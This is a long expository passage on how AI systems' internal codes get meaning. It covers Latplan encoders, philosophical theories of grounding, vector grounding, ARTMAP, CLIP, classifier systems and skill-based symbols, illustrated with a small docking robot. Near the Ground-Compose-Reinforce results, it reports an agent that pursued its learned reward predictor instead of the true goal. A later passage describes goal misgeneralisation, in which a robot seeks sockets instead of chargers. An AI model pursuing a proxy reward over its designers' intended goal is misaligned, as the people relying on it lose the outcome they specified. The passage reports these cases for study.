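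The gains with the oracle were uneven. At 64 bits, the two light puzzles accounted for 39 of the 42 additional solutions. At 100 bits, the digit puzzle stayed at 0 out of 20 despite its very low variance, so stable bits are evidently not sufficient. The strength of the penalty also mattered more than one would expect from the variance figures. With α = 0.2, the oracle totals were 21, 10 and 2, the last of which is below the original encoder's 6.

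Asai and Kajino tested the effect on search time separately, with weaker noise and the learned action model. Of the 238 problems that Latplan solved with both encoders, the zero-suppressed encoder led to a smaller search in 172 and a shorter running time in 191.

The penalty made reconstructions less accurate when the code was small. With 100 or 1,000 bits, the mean squared error barely changed. With 36 bits, it rose from below 0.0001 to 0.0091 on the digit puzzle and to 0.028 on one of the photograph puzzles. The smaller encoder had few spare bits to switch off, so the penalty also suppressed useful ones. Asai and Kajino recommend giving the encoder more bits than it needs and letting the penalty remove the surplus.

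### A different target for unused bits

In the 2021 version, Asai and colleagues dropped the separate penalty as ad hoc and changed the target instead. Training now pulls each bit towards being true with a small probability ε, such as 0.1. Apart from a constant, the term for one bit, now in natural logarithms, becomes

−H(q) + αq, with α = ln((1 − ε)/ε),

so a penalty on true bits follows directly from the choice of target. For ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2. This version uses the correct sign, so the term still favours some randomness, but a bit that the decoder ignores now settles at q = 0.1 and not at 0.5. It is then well below the threshold, and a little noise in the image is unlikely to flip it.

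In tests with noisy images, bits trained with ε = 0.1 varied less than bits trained with the fair-coin target, and fewer of them ever changed. The overall fit to the images was about the same. With ε = 0.1, the action model also tended to predict the next bit string more accurately, presumably because random flips had made the same move appear to have different results.

Asai and colleagues warn against judging an encoder by stability alone. If training fails and every bit is always 0, the code is perfectly stable and the next state is easy to predict, but the encoder gives every situation the same code.

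## Symbol grounding, and meanings given by a designer or teacher

A code can be stable and separate exactly the right situations, and its index still means nothing by itself. Suppose an engineer shuffles the small robot's 16 codes with a permutation σ, which turns each code c into another code σ(c), and makes the change everywhere:

- The encoder outputs σ(c) wherever it used to output c.
- The policy table moves each row to the new code, π′(σ(c)) = π(c).
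- The world model does the same, P′(σ(c′) | σ(c), a) = P(c′ | c, a), where a is the action.

The robot then makes the same movements as before and docks just as often. Its codes also carry the same information about the charger, because mutual information depends on probabilities, not on names. The codes can be ordered in 16! ≈ 21 trillion ways, and nobody could tell from the robot's behaviour which one it uses. The original bit strings showed which strips contained a bar, and most shuffled ones don't, but this doesn't affect the robot because its tables treat each code as a whole.

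If the engineer shuffles only the encoder's codes, the robot fails at once. For example, with 0110 and 0000 swapped, it would drive forward at blank walls. So the pattern 0110 is arbitrary, but its links to images, actions and other codes are not. Accounts of meaning differ mainly in which of these links they rely on.

### Harnad's problem and his answer

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who interpret it. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that every entry leads to more unknown characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they know what the world is like. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning a first language,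 and a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Attaching a camera to the program does not fully solve the problem, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the right objects from the images.

His own proposal builds meaning from the senses upwards, in three layers:

1. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of what reaches the senses. It allows a system to judge how similar two inputs are.
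2. A categorical representation keeps only the features that reliably separate members of a category from everything likely to be confused with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn most of these from examples with feedback about the right name.
3. A symbolic representation combines the names of categories. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight.

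In Harnad's terms, the robot's camera frame is roughly an icon and its code is roughly a category. He calls a list of category names only "an inert taxonomy" until the names can combine into descriptions. If the robot also had a detector for blinking lights, a designer could define a charger as a bar that blinks, which would exclude a steady lamp. The two detectors would connect the new symbol to the world, and their errors would carry over to it.

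Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that linking a symbol to an icon only connects one internal representation to another. If the icon is about a horse because it resembles one, then its meaning comes from the resemblance, which needs its own explanation. Harnad's 1990 paper gives a partial answer. The path from horse to icon to category is causal, and the test is whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. But the test does not settle who decides what the symbols refer to. If a robot produces 0110 for every charger and every lamp, whether it identifies things well depends on whether someone takes 0110 to refer to bright bars or to chargers.

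### When a lamp sets off the charger code

In the 800 frames recorded earlier, 0110 occurred 300 times, always with a charger in view. Suppose someone then brings in a lamp that looks two pixels wide, and the robot records 0110 in another 100 frames, with only the lamp in view. Any account of what gives a code its meaning should explain why 0110 is a mistake in these 100 frames, if it is.

Fred Dretske's 1981 account bases meaning on information. A signal carries the information that a charger is present only if the probability of a charger, given the signal and the background conditions, is 1. With the lamp in the room, that probability is 300/400 = 0.75, so 0110 no longer carries that information. It does carry the information that a charger or a lamp is present, which is true in all 400 frames, so the robot never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A looser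 rule, that a code means whatever most often causes it, allows for mistakes but makes meaning depend on how often each cause occurs. After another 300 lamp frames, 0110 would mean "lamp", and producing it in response to a charger would count as a mistake.

Dretske suggested that a code gets its meaning from a learning period in which only chargers set it off. Jerry Fodor replied that a lamp would also have set it off during that period, if there had been one. Another approach, used in Stuart Armstrong's 2018 criterion, is to specify the environments in which a code is supposed to track a feature. This makes it well defined whether the code tracks the feature, but doesn't settle whether the code is wrong outside those environments.

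Ruth Millikan's 1984 account relies on function. A code is about the condition that explains why using it succeeded in the past. The robot's policy has "drive forward" in the row for 0110 because, during training, a charger was there and driving forward earned a reward. The lamp frames are then genuine errors, because the code still has its function when it fails to perform it, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

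It is hard to specify exactly what the code's job is. The training history fits "charger", but it also fits "bright bar two pixels wide", and under the second description, applying the code to a lamp is not an error. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing, whether it is a fly or a pellet. Millikan looks at what the user of the signal needs. The robot never earned a reward from a bright bar without a charger behind it, so "charger" explains its success better. But this approach can't separate features that always occurred together in training. If every charger stood beside a wall socket, and the robot's reward came from the pair, its history would not determine which of the two the code was about.

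Millikan's account also makes meaning depend on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined an exact copy of himself that forms by chance in a swamp and has no history. On this account, nothing in the copy's head would be about anything. If an engineer copies a trained policy table to a new robot, one can say that the new table inherits its function from the original, but if a random number generator happened to produce the same table, it would have no function to inherit, even though the two robots would behave identically.

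In a third group of accounts, which Ned Block, Robert Brandom and others developed for language, a symbol's meaning depends on its role among other symbols. For example, part of knowing what "bachelor" means is knowing that bachelors are unmarried. In the robot, the corresponding relations are the regularities among codes, movements and rewards. These stay the same under any consistent shuffling of the codes, which makes them an attractive basis for meaning.

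However, several different worlds can fit the same set of relations. If we reverse every bit string, so that 1000 becomes 0001, and exchange "turn left" with "turn right", the robot's world model in a symmetrical room is exactly the same table as before. The relations between codes therefore can't determine whether 1000 means "bar on the left" or "bar on the right". The motors can, but they connect the codes to the world, not to other codes. Roles also don't clearly determine what the robot got wrong about the lamp. It expected a reward and didn't get one, so the error could be in the code ("this isn't a charger") or in the prediction ("bright bars don't always give rewards").

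Of the three accounts, the one based on function seems to handle mistakes best, but it makes meaning depend on history. Dretske himself moved towards it in 1988, when he proposed that a signal comes to represent what it indicates when learning recruits it to control behaviour because it indicates that.

### An encyclopaedia in an unknown script

A weaker claim about roles is easier to defend, namely that statistics among symbols are evidence about their meanings even if they don't fix them. Nobody could use a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Minoan Crete. If someone then found a few pages with the same text in Linear A and English, the whole encyclopaedia would become readable, even though its entropy hadn't changed and the bilingual pages contained only a tiny part of the facts.

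A short key can turn the encyclopaedia into facts because its writers used words in regular ways to describe the world, and the relations among the words preserve some of that regularity. If the encyclopaedia had been a random string of characters, the key itself would have had to contain all the facts.

A decipherer can use those relations before finding any key. Suppose a word is equally likely to mean "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and another word almost certainly means "fur". If 80% of entries about rabbits mention fur and 10% of entries about meals do, an entry containing both words raises the probability of "rabbit" from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89. Each such guess supports others, although none is certain.

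Suppose the robot turns on the spot in a room with one charger and otherwise blank walls, and each turn moves the bar by one column. Its log contains eight codes, one for the blank wall and seven for the positions of the bar. If someone scrambles the names of the codes and of the two turns, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match codes to scenes, or 15.3 bits of uncertainty. The blank wall's code can be identified because it is the only one that repeats for many steps. The other seven always appear in the same order or its reverse, so the log alone narrows the matches to two, which are mirror images of each other. A key with a single entry ("code 12 is the bar at the far left") settles which is right.

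The statistics supplied over 14 bits and the key only one. But this works only for a reader who already knows that the log comes from a robot turning past a bar. In 2017 Alexis Conneau and colleagues went further with real languages, matching words between pairs such as English and Spanish from the statistics of separate texts, without a dictionary. Someone who reads neither language would learn nothing from the result about what the words refer to. Statistics can replace much of a translation key, but the reader still needs a way to connect the words or codes to a language or an experience they already have.

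In 2020 this line of thought led to a forecast that models trained only to imitate text would level off near the best human ability, because they could imitate people without modelling the physical world. No such plateau has appeared, but the leading models are no longer a clear test of the forecast, because they are now also trained with images, feedback and tools.

### Vectors instead of symbols

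Language models compute with vectors, and so do most encoders before the step that chooses a code. The permutation argument still applies. If an engineer replaces every vector z by Az, where A is any invertible matrix, and replaces the next layer's weights W by WA⁻¹, then the next layer computes WA⁻¹Az = Wz, as before. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the vectors aren't arbitrary as symbols are. But similarity is a relation between vectors, which leaves open whether any of them is about the world. They call this question the vector grounding problem.

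Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the vector grounding problem is solvable. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), combines Dretske's account with Millikan's to set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing through a causal chain, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. For a language model, the causal chain runs through the people who wrote its training text. In a 2026 blog post about the paper, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say the selection comes mainly from fine-tuning, the further training in which models learn to give more accurate answers. Internal states that survive this training do so partly because they carry information about how things are.

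Their account implies that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have states about the world. A model that receives pixels could have states only about patterns of pixels, unless its training rewarded it for getting something right about the scene. By this standard, the small robot's codes qualify only after its policy has learned from docking. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary feedback controller, such as an oven thermostat, to guide successful behaviour. The two authors could probably accept that such a controller has states about temperature, since they say that having content doesn't require a mind or understanding.

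Harnad rejected the proposal soon after its first version appeared. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he distinguishes direct grounding, the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to, from indirect grounding through other words. He cites his earlier work on dictionaries, which found that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the rest. Grounding those words directly requires senses and a body, which he thinks no amount of text can replace.

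More recent replies also focus on the human link in the chain:

- Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. In their formal description, people have a direct relation of experience to states of the world. A language model has only text that people have already grounded, and people have to interpret its output.
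- Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that accounts based on selection earned their credibility from animals that had to feed and flee. Training selects a language model for adequate language, so its connection to the world belongs to the human raters.
- *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a conditional claim. If a model's vectors refer to anything, it is because people's use of words has left relations in language, and because training can turn these into stable numerical relations inside the model.

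Cojocariu's objection is strongest where raters judge only how an answer sounds. If they check the answer against the facts, the facts indirectly influence which internal states survive. The objection doesn't apply in the same form to a robot that learns from docking, because contact with the charger produces its reward. But once a person starts to label the robot's codes, the robot also depends on that person's connection to the world.

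### Detectors and labels

The most direct way to give a code a meaning is to program it. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, accepted typed commands about blocks in a simulated world. Its rules tied words such as "red" and "block" directly to properties of the simulated objects, so it could never mistake a block for a ball. A real camera provides no list of objects, so a designer has to write a detector, such as the small robot's filter and thresholds. When writing it, the designer decides that 0110 means "charger ahead". The meaning is clear to the designer, but the detector is reliable only if nothing else in the room looks like a bright bar two pixels wide.

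A teacher can label examples instead of writing rules. ARTMAP, which Gail Carpenter, Stephen Grossberg and John Reynolds introduced in 1991, adds such labels to adaptive resonance theory and links each category to one label. When the winning category predicts the wrong label, the system raises the vigilance just above that category's match value, so the category fails the vigilance test and the search continues. The vigilance returns to its normal level after the input.

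Suppose the small robot uses fuzzy ART on its four strip outputs, divided by 100, with a vigilance of 0.85. Its category labelled "charger" represents a charger bar on columns 3 and 4, with the values (0, 0.4, 0, 0). The sunlit door frame then produces (0, 0.8, 0, 0). This matches the charger category at 3.6/4 = 0.9, so without labels the two would share a code. When the teacher says "door", the system raises its vigilance above 0.9, rejects the charger category and creates a new one, so the categories become finer only where the labels require it.

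This creates fewer categories than raising the vigilance everywhere, but the teacher decides which distinctions matter. The robot has learned to separate the charger from the door frame beside it, a distinction it doesn't need because turning left is the right response to both. Conversely, if the teacher labels every view of the charger "charger", the labels won't make the system separate views that call for different turns.

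### Tutors and captions

In a tutoring game, the learner also takes part in choosing the examples. Luc Steels and Frédéric Kaplan used games of this kind around 2000 to teach a robot dog the names of its toys. With the small robot, a tutor could say a word whenever the robot faces something, and the robot could count which codes occur with which words:

| Code | "charger" | "door" |
|---|---|---|
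| 0110 | 6 | 0 |
| 0100 | 2 | 5 |
| 0010 | 2 | 5 |

If the tutor now asks what the robot sees and the robot's code is 0100, the best guess is "door", with an estimated probability of 5/7 ≈ 0.71. The robot can also turn slightly before it answers, which helps because a charger bar will give 0110 at some point in the turn and the door frame never will. A learner that has only a fixed set of labelled images can't do this. After the robot answers, the tutor's reply ("yes", or the correct word) adds another count to the table.

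Captions from the internet provide supervision on a much larger scale. CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2021, trains one network for images and another for text. For a batch of N matching pairs, let s(i, j) be the similarity between the vector of image i and the vector of caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ)],

where τ is a temperature. A second term does the same for each caption. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own caption and 0.4 to the only other one, then with τ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.993 and the loss is close to zero. Training on 400 million pairs let CLIP name the object in a photograph by choosing the closest of 1,000 short captions. It was right 76.2% of the time on a standard test, about as often as a well-known classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs from the same collection.

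A designer can name the codes of a discrete encoder in the same way, by finding the caption whose vector is nearest to each codebook vector. This requires both vectors to lie in the same trained space. Using words as codes does not by itself give the codes the meanings of those words. In 2023 Hao Liu, Wilson Yan and Pieter Abbeel used a language model's word vectors as the fixed codebook of an image autoencoder, which then encoded every image as a string of English words. The strings didn't read as descriptions of the images, because the autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct the images and the words served as arbitrary labels for that task.

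When images are aligned with captions, two vectors can be close because the image and the text often occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as the same kind of statistical relation, extended across two media. The link to the world comes from the people who looked at a scene and described it. They tend to leave out what they find obvious, so a code learned from captions may be good at separating breeds of dog but poor at distinguishing a door two metres away from one three metres away.

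### Learning symbols and combining them

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, tested how far a small set of labels could take an agent. One of their environments is a grid world that the agent sees as images, with red, green and blue triangles and circles. The vocabulary has five symbols, one for each colour and shape. The method works as follows:

1. Ground: a neural network learns to tell which symbols are true in each state, from recorded runs in which every step has labels.
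2. Compose: a person describes a task in a formal language built from these symbols, such as "reach a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one". The description is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages that specifies which condition leads to the next stage and what reward it brings.
3. Reinforce: the agent practises the task and rewards itself whenever its own network says that a condition holds. It never sees the true labels or rewards during practice.

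Rewards of this kind can be very rare, so the agent also learns from the recorded runs how close it is to making each symbol true or false. Five symbols require ten value functions, while 2³² (about 4 billion) logically different conditions can be written with them. To estimate the value of "red and triangle", the agent takes the smaller of the values for "red" and "triangle". This can mislead it when a red circle and a blue triangle are nearby but a red triangle is far away. However, the agent uses the estimates only as hints during learning, and the method adds them in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

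The second environment is a simulated robot arm with two drawers and three boxes. Li and colleagues compared the method with a network that imitates the recorded runs from a description of the whole task, and with a network trained to predict the reward for each test task directly. The scores are average returns:

| Task | Best recorded run | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Imitation | Direct reward prediction |
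|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The same, as many times as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.84 | −0.14 |
| Lift the red box and hold it | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The recorded runs in the grid world came from random movements, so they contained few successes to imitate. Learning five symbols needs far fewer examples than learning whole tasks, because every step of every run gives information about each symbol. This is close to the benefit Harnad hoped would come from combining grounded names. The hints mattered most with the robot arm, where the agent scored 0 on every task without them.

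With the robot arm, the agent trained with the direct reward predictor earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels. It had learned a meaning for success that differed from the designers', and more practice only made it better at pursuing the wrong one. The same could happen with Ground-Compose-Reinforce if its symbol detector were wrong in states that the agent reaches through practice but the recordings don't cover.

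Li and colleagues wrote by hand the function that produced the labels in both environments, and they used the same function to score the agents. The results therefore show good agreement with the designers' meanings. People could supply the labels instead, but the experiments don't show how human labelling errors would affect the method.

An agent can also fail to combine words that it understands separately. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *A framework for auditing grounding claims*, describe a grid-world agent that interprets each of six words accurately but fails on a combination it hasn't met before. The agent would have succeeded if it had applied the rule of combination to its own interpretations, so those interpretations did not cause the failure. Li and colleagues avoid this failure by programming the rules of combination and learning only the symbols.

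### A ban on meanings from outside

All these methods violate the zero semantical commitment condition, which Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed in 2005. Under this condition, an explanation of how symbols get their meaning must not presuppose any meanings. The agent may start with senses, memory and the ability to compute, but not with built-in meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside. Hand-built detectors violate the ban on built-in meanings, and labels, tutors and captions violate the ban on outside ones. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed fifteen years of proposals and found that none met the condition. Harnad's proposal failed because its neural network needs feedback about the right names, which has to come from someone who knows them.

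The condition makes sense if the question is how meaning can arise at all, because an answer that starts with a teacher leaves the teacher's own meanings unexplained. In 2007 Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution, in which an agent's first meanings are the internal states that accompany its actions. Vincent Müller argued in 2015 that no solution, including theirs, can satisfy the condition.

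Steels declared the grounding problem solved in 2008, largely because of experiments in which artificial agents developed their own colour categories and agreed on names for them. Researchers had programmed the learning mechanisms and the rules of interaction, but not the categories or the names. On this view, it is enough that the agent makes its own meanings, and it would be excessive to demand that nobody design its learning mechanisms. Animals also inherit theirs from evolution, and children learn most of their words from adults, so a rule that excluded taught meanings would exclude most human words. Taddeo and Floridi can reply that a child who learns a word can already mean things, whereas they want to know how that ability begins.

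Quigley and Maynard separate the two questions in their audit: what a system's symbols mean by a stated standard, and where the mechanisms behind them came from. They classify a mechanism as learned, imported from another system or designed, and they count learning from a teacher's labels as the system's own learning. A system can do well on this audit even if the best explanation of its success violates Taddeo and Floridi's condition. By these criteria, the small robot has a designed encoder and, if it learned from docking, a learned policy. A copy of that policy in a second robot would be imported, unless the auditor counts the first robot's training as part of the second one's history.

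The looser standard is usually the useful one for engineers, who have no reason to withhold a label from a robot that needs to find its charger today. The strict condition is hard to apply even to agents without teachers, because the designer of a learning agent normally chooses its reward. A reward of 1 for docking reflects the designer's view of what is good for the robot, but it doesn't specify which of the robot's 16 codes goes with a charger, so the robot has to find that out by acting.

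## Meaning learned from reward and action

A learning classifier system is an agent that receives a bit string and learns by trial and error what to do with it. John Holland proposed the idea in 1976, and two years later he and Judith Reitman built the first one, CS-1. It learned to find rewards in a small maze, then learned a larger maze faster than an untrained copy did. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) traces the development from CS-1 to XCS, which Stewart Wilson published in 1995 and which most later systems build on. In 1981, Wilson used a system based on CS-1 to centre a camera, a task similar to the small robot's. An image-processing stage turned the picture into bits for the system.

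In 1985 Wilson applied the approach to a simulated animal, or animat, in a grid world. The animat sensed the eight cells around it and could move into any free one. It learned routes to food, but the method did not favour short ones, so Wilson added an estimate of the number of steps to the reward. His 1994 system, ZCS, used a discount factor instead.

### Rules over 0, 1 and #

A classifier system stores its knowledge as rules, each with a condition and an action. A condition is a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # means "don't care". For example, 1##0 matches 4 of the 16 four-bit strings: 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. A condition with k #s matches 2ᵏ strings.

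The robot has 3⁴ = 81 possible conditions and three actions, which makes 243 possible rules. This is more than the 48 entries of a full table with 16 codes and 3 actions, but the robot needs only a few of the rules. Suppose driving forward always ends an episode, with a reward of 1 if the charger is straight ahead and 0 if the robot hits a wall. Three rules then cover all 16 table entries for driving forward:

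| Rule | Codes matched | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| #11# → forward | 4 | 1 |
| #0## → forward | 8 | 0 |
| ##0# → forward | 8 | 0 |

Four codes match both of the last two rules. The first rule also matches 0111, 1110 and 1111, but a single bar two pixels wide never produces these codes, so the robot can't test the rule on them.

### One learning episode

XCS stores three numbers with each rule: a predicted payoff p, an average prediction error ε and a fitness F that depends on how accurate the rule is. Each step works as follows:

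1. Matching: the system collects every rule whose condition matches the current code.
2. Prediction: for each action, it averages the predicted payoffs of the matching rules that propose it, weighted by their fitness.
3. Action: it usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes a random one, in order to explore.
4. Payoff: the payoff R is the reward just received plus γ times the highest prediction for the next code. If the episode has ended, R is the reward alone.
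5. Update: every matching rule that proposed the chosen action changes its prediction by p ← p + β(R − p), where β is a learning rate.

Suppose the robot starts with the code 0100, β is 0.2, γ is 0.9 and the system contains these five rules:

| Rule | Fitness | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01## → left | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.526 |
| 0##0 → right | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ##0# → forward | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
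| #1## → forward | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| #11# → forward | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The first four rules match 0100. The prediction for driving forward is (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40)/1.0 = 0.16, compared with 0.50 for left and 0.30 for right, so the robot turns left and the code becomes 0110. The prediction for driving forward is now (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.80)/0.8 = 0.70, the highest of the three. The turn earned no reward, so its payoff is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, and the prediction of the first rule rises from 0.50 to 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.526. The robot then drives forward and docks, and the reward of 1 raises the predictions of the last two rules.

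Over many episodes, the value of docking spreads backwards in this way. Turning left eventually has a value of 0.9 on 0100, 0.81 on 1100 and about 0.73 on 1000, where the robot needs three turns before it can drive forward. In such a system, a code comes to mean how much reward the agent can expect from taking a given action now.

### Why XCS rewards accuracy

The episode also raised the prediction of #1## → forward, which is a bad rule. It is right on 0110 but wrong on 0100 and 1100. If the robot drives forward equally often in right and wrong cases, the rule's prediction hovers around 0.5 and is always off by about 0.5. XCS keeps track of this with

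ε ← ε + β(|R − p| − ε).

It then computes the rule's accuracy κ. With commonly used settings, κ = 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and κ = 0.1(ε/ε₀)⁻⁵ otherwise. F then moves towards the rule's share of the total accuracy of all rules updated in the same step. With ε₀ = 0.01, an error of 0.5 gives an accuracy of less than a billionth, so the bad rule soon has almost no influence on the robot's choices.

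A genetic algorithm creates new rules. From time to time it picks two fit rules that have just proposed the same action, swaps parts of their conditions, changes a few symbols at random and adds the results to the population. It deletes other rules to make room. Among equally accurate rules, the more general ones tend to spread because they match more often and so get more chances to be copied. A more general rule has this advantage only if the extra codes it covers actually occur. In the robot's world, #11# matches no more often than 0110, so it is no more likely to spread.

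Many earlier systems used payoff as fitness. In Holland's standard design of 1980, each rule's strength grew with the credit it received, and the genetic algorithm favoured strong rules. It could therefore favour an unreliable rule that earns 0.5 on average over a reliable rule for reaching a weak charger worth 0.2. Bull suggests that, in hindsight, Holland's most significant change was perhaps giving up CS-1's emphasis on accurate prediction.

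Accuracy is a less reliable measure of a rule when rewards vary by chance. If the same action on the same code sometimes earns a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, even the best possible rule has a large prediction error. This may be why ZCS, which judges rules by strength instead, has done better than XCS on some noisy problems, as Bull reports.

### What payoff does and doesn't separate

Suppose an engineer gives the robot a fifth bit that is 1 when the room is bright. If the charger works day and night, the bit doesn't affect any reward, and the most general accurate rules have a # in the fifth place. If the room is bright half the time, the bit still carries one bit of information about the lighting, but it doesn't affect the robot's behaviour. If someone starts switching off the charger in the dark, driving forward earns a reward of 1 on 01101 and 0 on 01100. The rule #11## → forward then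 becomes inaccurate and more specific rules replace it, so the fifth bit now affects the robot's behaviour even though the encoder hasn't changed.

XCS can also separate codes that call for the same action. Turning left is the correct action for both 1000 and 1100, but the payoff is 0.73 for one and 0.81 for the other, so the rule 1#00 → left has an error of about 0.04. If the designer sets the error tolerance to 0.01, the rule's accuracy is only about 0.0001, and XCS will tend to keep two separate rules. With a tolerance of 0.05, the general rule counts as fully accurate, so the choice of tolerance helps determine which differences become part of a code's meaning.

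An agent can't use reward to tell apart features that always occur together, such as a charger and the wall socket beside it. A robot trained on such pairs may later seek out sockets without chargers, an example of goal misgeneralisation. Reward can also give meaning to signals between agents, if both receive more reward when one responds correctly to the other's signal.

An agent can avoid tying every category to reward by learning the categories separately. In 1982 Lashon Booker built GOFER, which used two classifier systems. The first looked for regularities in the input, while the second received the resulting categories and earned reward for using them well. The first system could therefore form a category for the lighting before the lighting made any difference to the charger, but it would also learn some categories that never become useful.

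### Movements that keep a detector active

The simulated agent of Choe and Bhamidipati has no charger, food or other goal in its environment. It senses only which of its four orientation detectors is active, and it earns reward when a movement leaves that detector active. The researchers propose that such movements reflect what the detector responds to. If a line at 45° runs through the agent's window, sliding the window along the line leaves the view unchanged, while moving it in another direction shifts the line within the window.

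The experiment used four images of 51 × 51 pixels, each with a single line three pixels wide, at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°. At each step, the agent moved its 9 × 9 pixel window across an image in one of eight directions. Its 4 × 8 table of detectors and directions started with random values between 0 and 1. After a movement in direction d with detector s active, the agent changed the entry by

r(s, d) ← r(s, d) + αf if the active detector stayed the same, and r(s, d) ← r(s, d) − αf if it changed.

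Here α is 0.01 and f is the number of consecutive steps with the same outcome, so a long run has a large effect. For example, ten successes in a row with the same entry add 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 0.55. All values stayed between 0 and 1.

Training usually took up to 500 steps per image. Afterwards, the two highest values in each row were for the two directions along the line, such as 45° and 225° for the 45° detector. These two values differed by at most 0.01, but that was enough to keep the agent moving one way instead of switching back and forth. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. In tests, the window followed the line to its end and then reversed.

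Choe and Bhamidipati conclude that, for the agent, the meaning of a detector's signal is the pattern of movement that reliably keeps the detector active. The agent never saw the image or received a label, so the result supports the claim that acting can link a code to a property of the world. But the demonstration is small. The test images were the same as the training images, they contained no noise or clutter, and the detectors required an exact match.

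The result also depends on the available actions. Every action in the experiment moved the window. An agent that could stand still could keep any active detector active and earn full reward without learning anything about orientation. The small robot would have a similar problem at a blank wall, where the code stays 0000 through many turns. A reward for keeping the code constant might teach the robot to drive forward on 0110, because the bar stays in the middle as it grows, but it would also encourage the robot to keep facing blank walls.

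#### What the agent must already know

Assuming that the agent knows its own movements directly is a serious limitation, because the eight movement commands could be arbitrary codes too. The agent's table doesn't show that 45° and 225° are opposite directions, or that they are directions at all. In their second paper, from 2004, Choe and Bhamidipati point to a possible solution from David Philipona and colleagues. An agent can use its own commands to predict exactly the readings of sensors that report its body's position, but not those of sensors that respond to the outside world. It could use this difference to find out which signals come from its body. The body also limits the possible movements, which may make them easier to learn about than the outside world.

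Some senses don't fit the method well. What an agent smells often correlates little with what it does, although Choe and Bhamidipati mention evidence that sniffing can change a perceived smell. The method also seems unsuitable for the centre-surround cells of early vision, because it is hard to think of a movement that would keep such a cell's activity constant. They reply that the link between sensing and movement probably doesn't exist at such an early stage. They also cite the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who held that brain states can get their meaning either from skilled movement or from rewards and punishments. Smell and taste may get theirs mainly from rewards and punishments, because an animal uses them to judge what is good or bad for it.

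An earlier model, described by MacDorman (1997) in *Symbol grounding*, uses both reward and action. Its agents learn sensorimotor predictions, which link sensory input and movement to likely changes in what the agent senses and in its physiological variables, the internal quantities it has to regulate. In a simulation of the chemical sense of fish, the agent weighted each sensory dimension by its effect on these variables before dividing the sensory space into categories. Because its predictions included the results of its own movements, it could plan by working backwards from a desired outcome.

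The weighting offers a way to choose the distance measure, which the designer has to choose in competitive categorisation. Suppose the small robot measures room brightness and the filter output in the middle of the image. A charger in a bright room gives (80, 40), the same charger in a dark room gives (20, 40) and a blank wall in a bright room gives (80, 0). The two views of the charger are 60 apart, but the charger in the bright room is only 40 from the wall. If brightness hardly affects the robot's battery and gets a weight of 0.1, these distances become 6 and 40, and the two views of the charger are grouped together.

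### Symbols that name where skills start and end

To plan a longer task, a robot has to work out which skills can follow each other. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) derive a robot's symbols from this requirement, whereas Latplan gets its bits from reconstructing images. They define a skill as a controller with three parts: a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing movements and a condition for stopping. A skill's end set contains every state the robot might be in when the skill stops.

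A symbol is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the current state belongs to that set. Logical operations on symbols then correspond to operations on sets. "A and B" names the intersection of the two sets, "A or B" their union, and "not A" everything outside A.

#### A plan with two skills

Suppose the small robot gets better sensors that report the distance to its charger and the angle between the charger and its direction of travel. It has two skills:

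| Skill | Can start if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Face | the angle is at most 60° | the angle is at most 5°, the distance is unchanged |
| Dock | the angle is at most 10° and the distance is less than 3 m | the robot touches the charger |

The robot knows that the angle is at most 40° and that the charger is 1 to 2 m away. It can check the plan "Face, then Dock" as follows:

1. Every possible starting state has an angle of at most 60°, so Face can start.
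2. Face replaces the old restriction on the angle with a new one and leaves the distance alone. The robot will therefore end up in the intersection of "at most 5°" and "1 to 2 m away".
3. Every state in this intersection meets both conditions for Dock, so the plan is certain to work.

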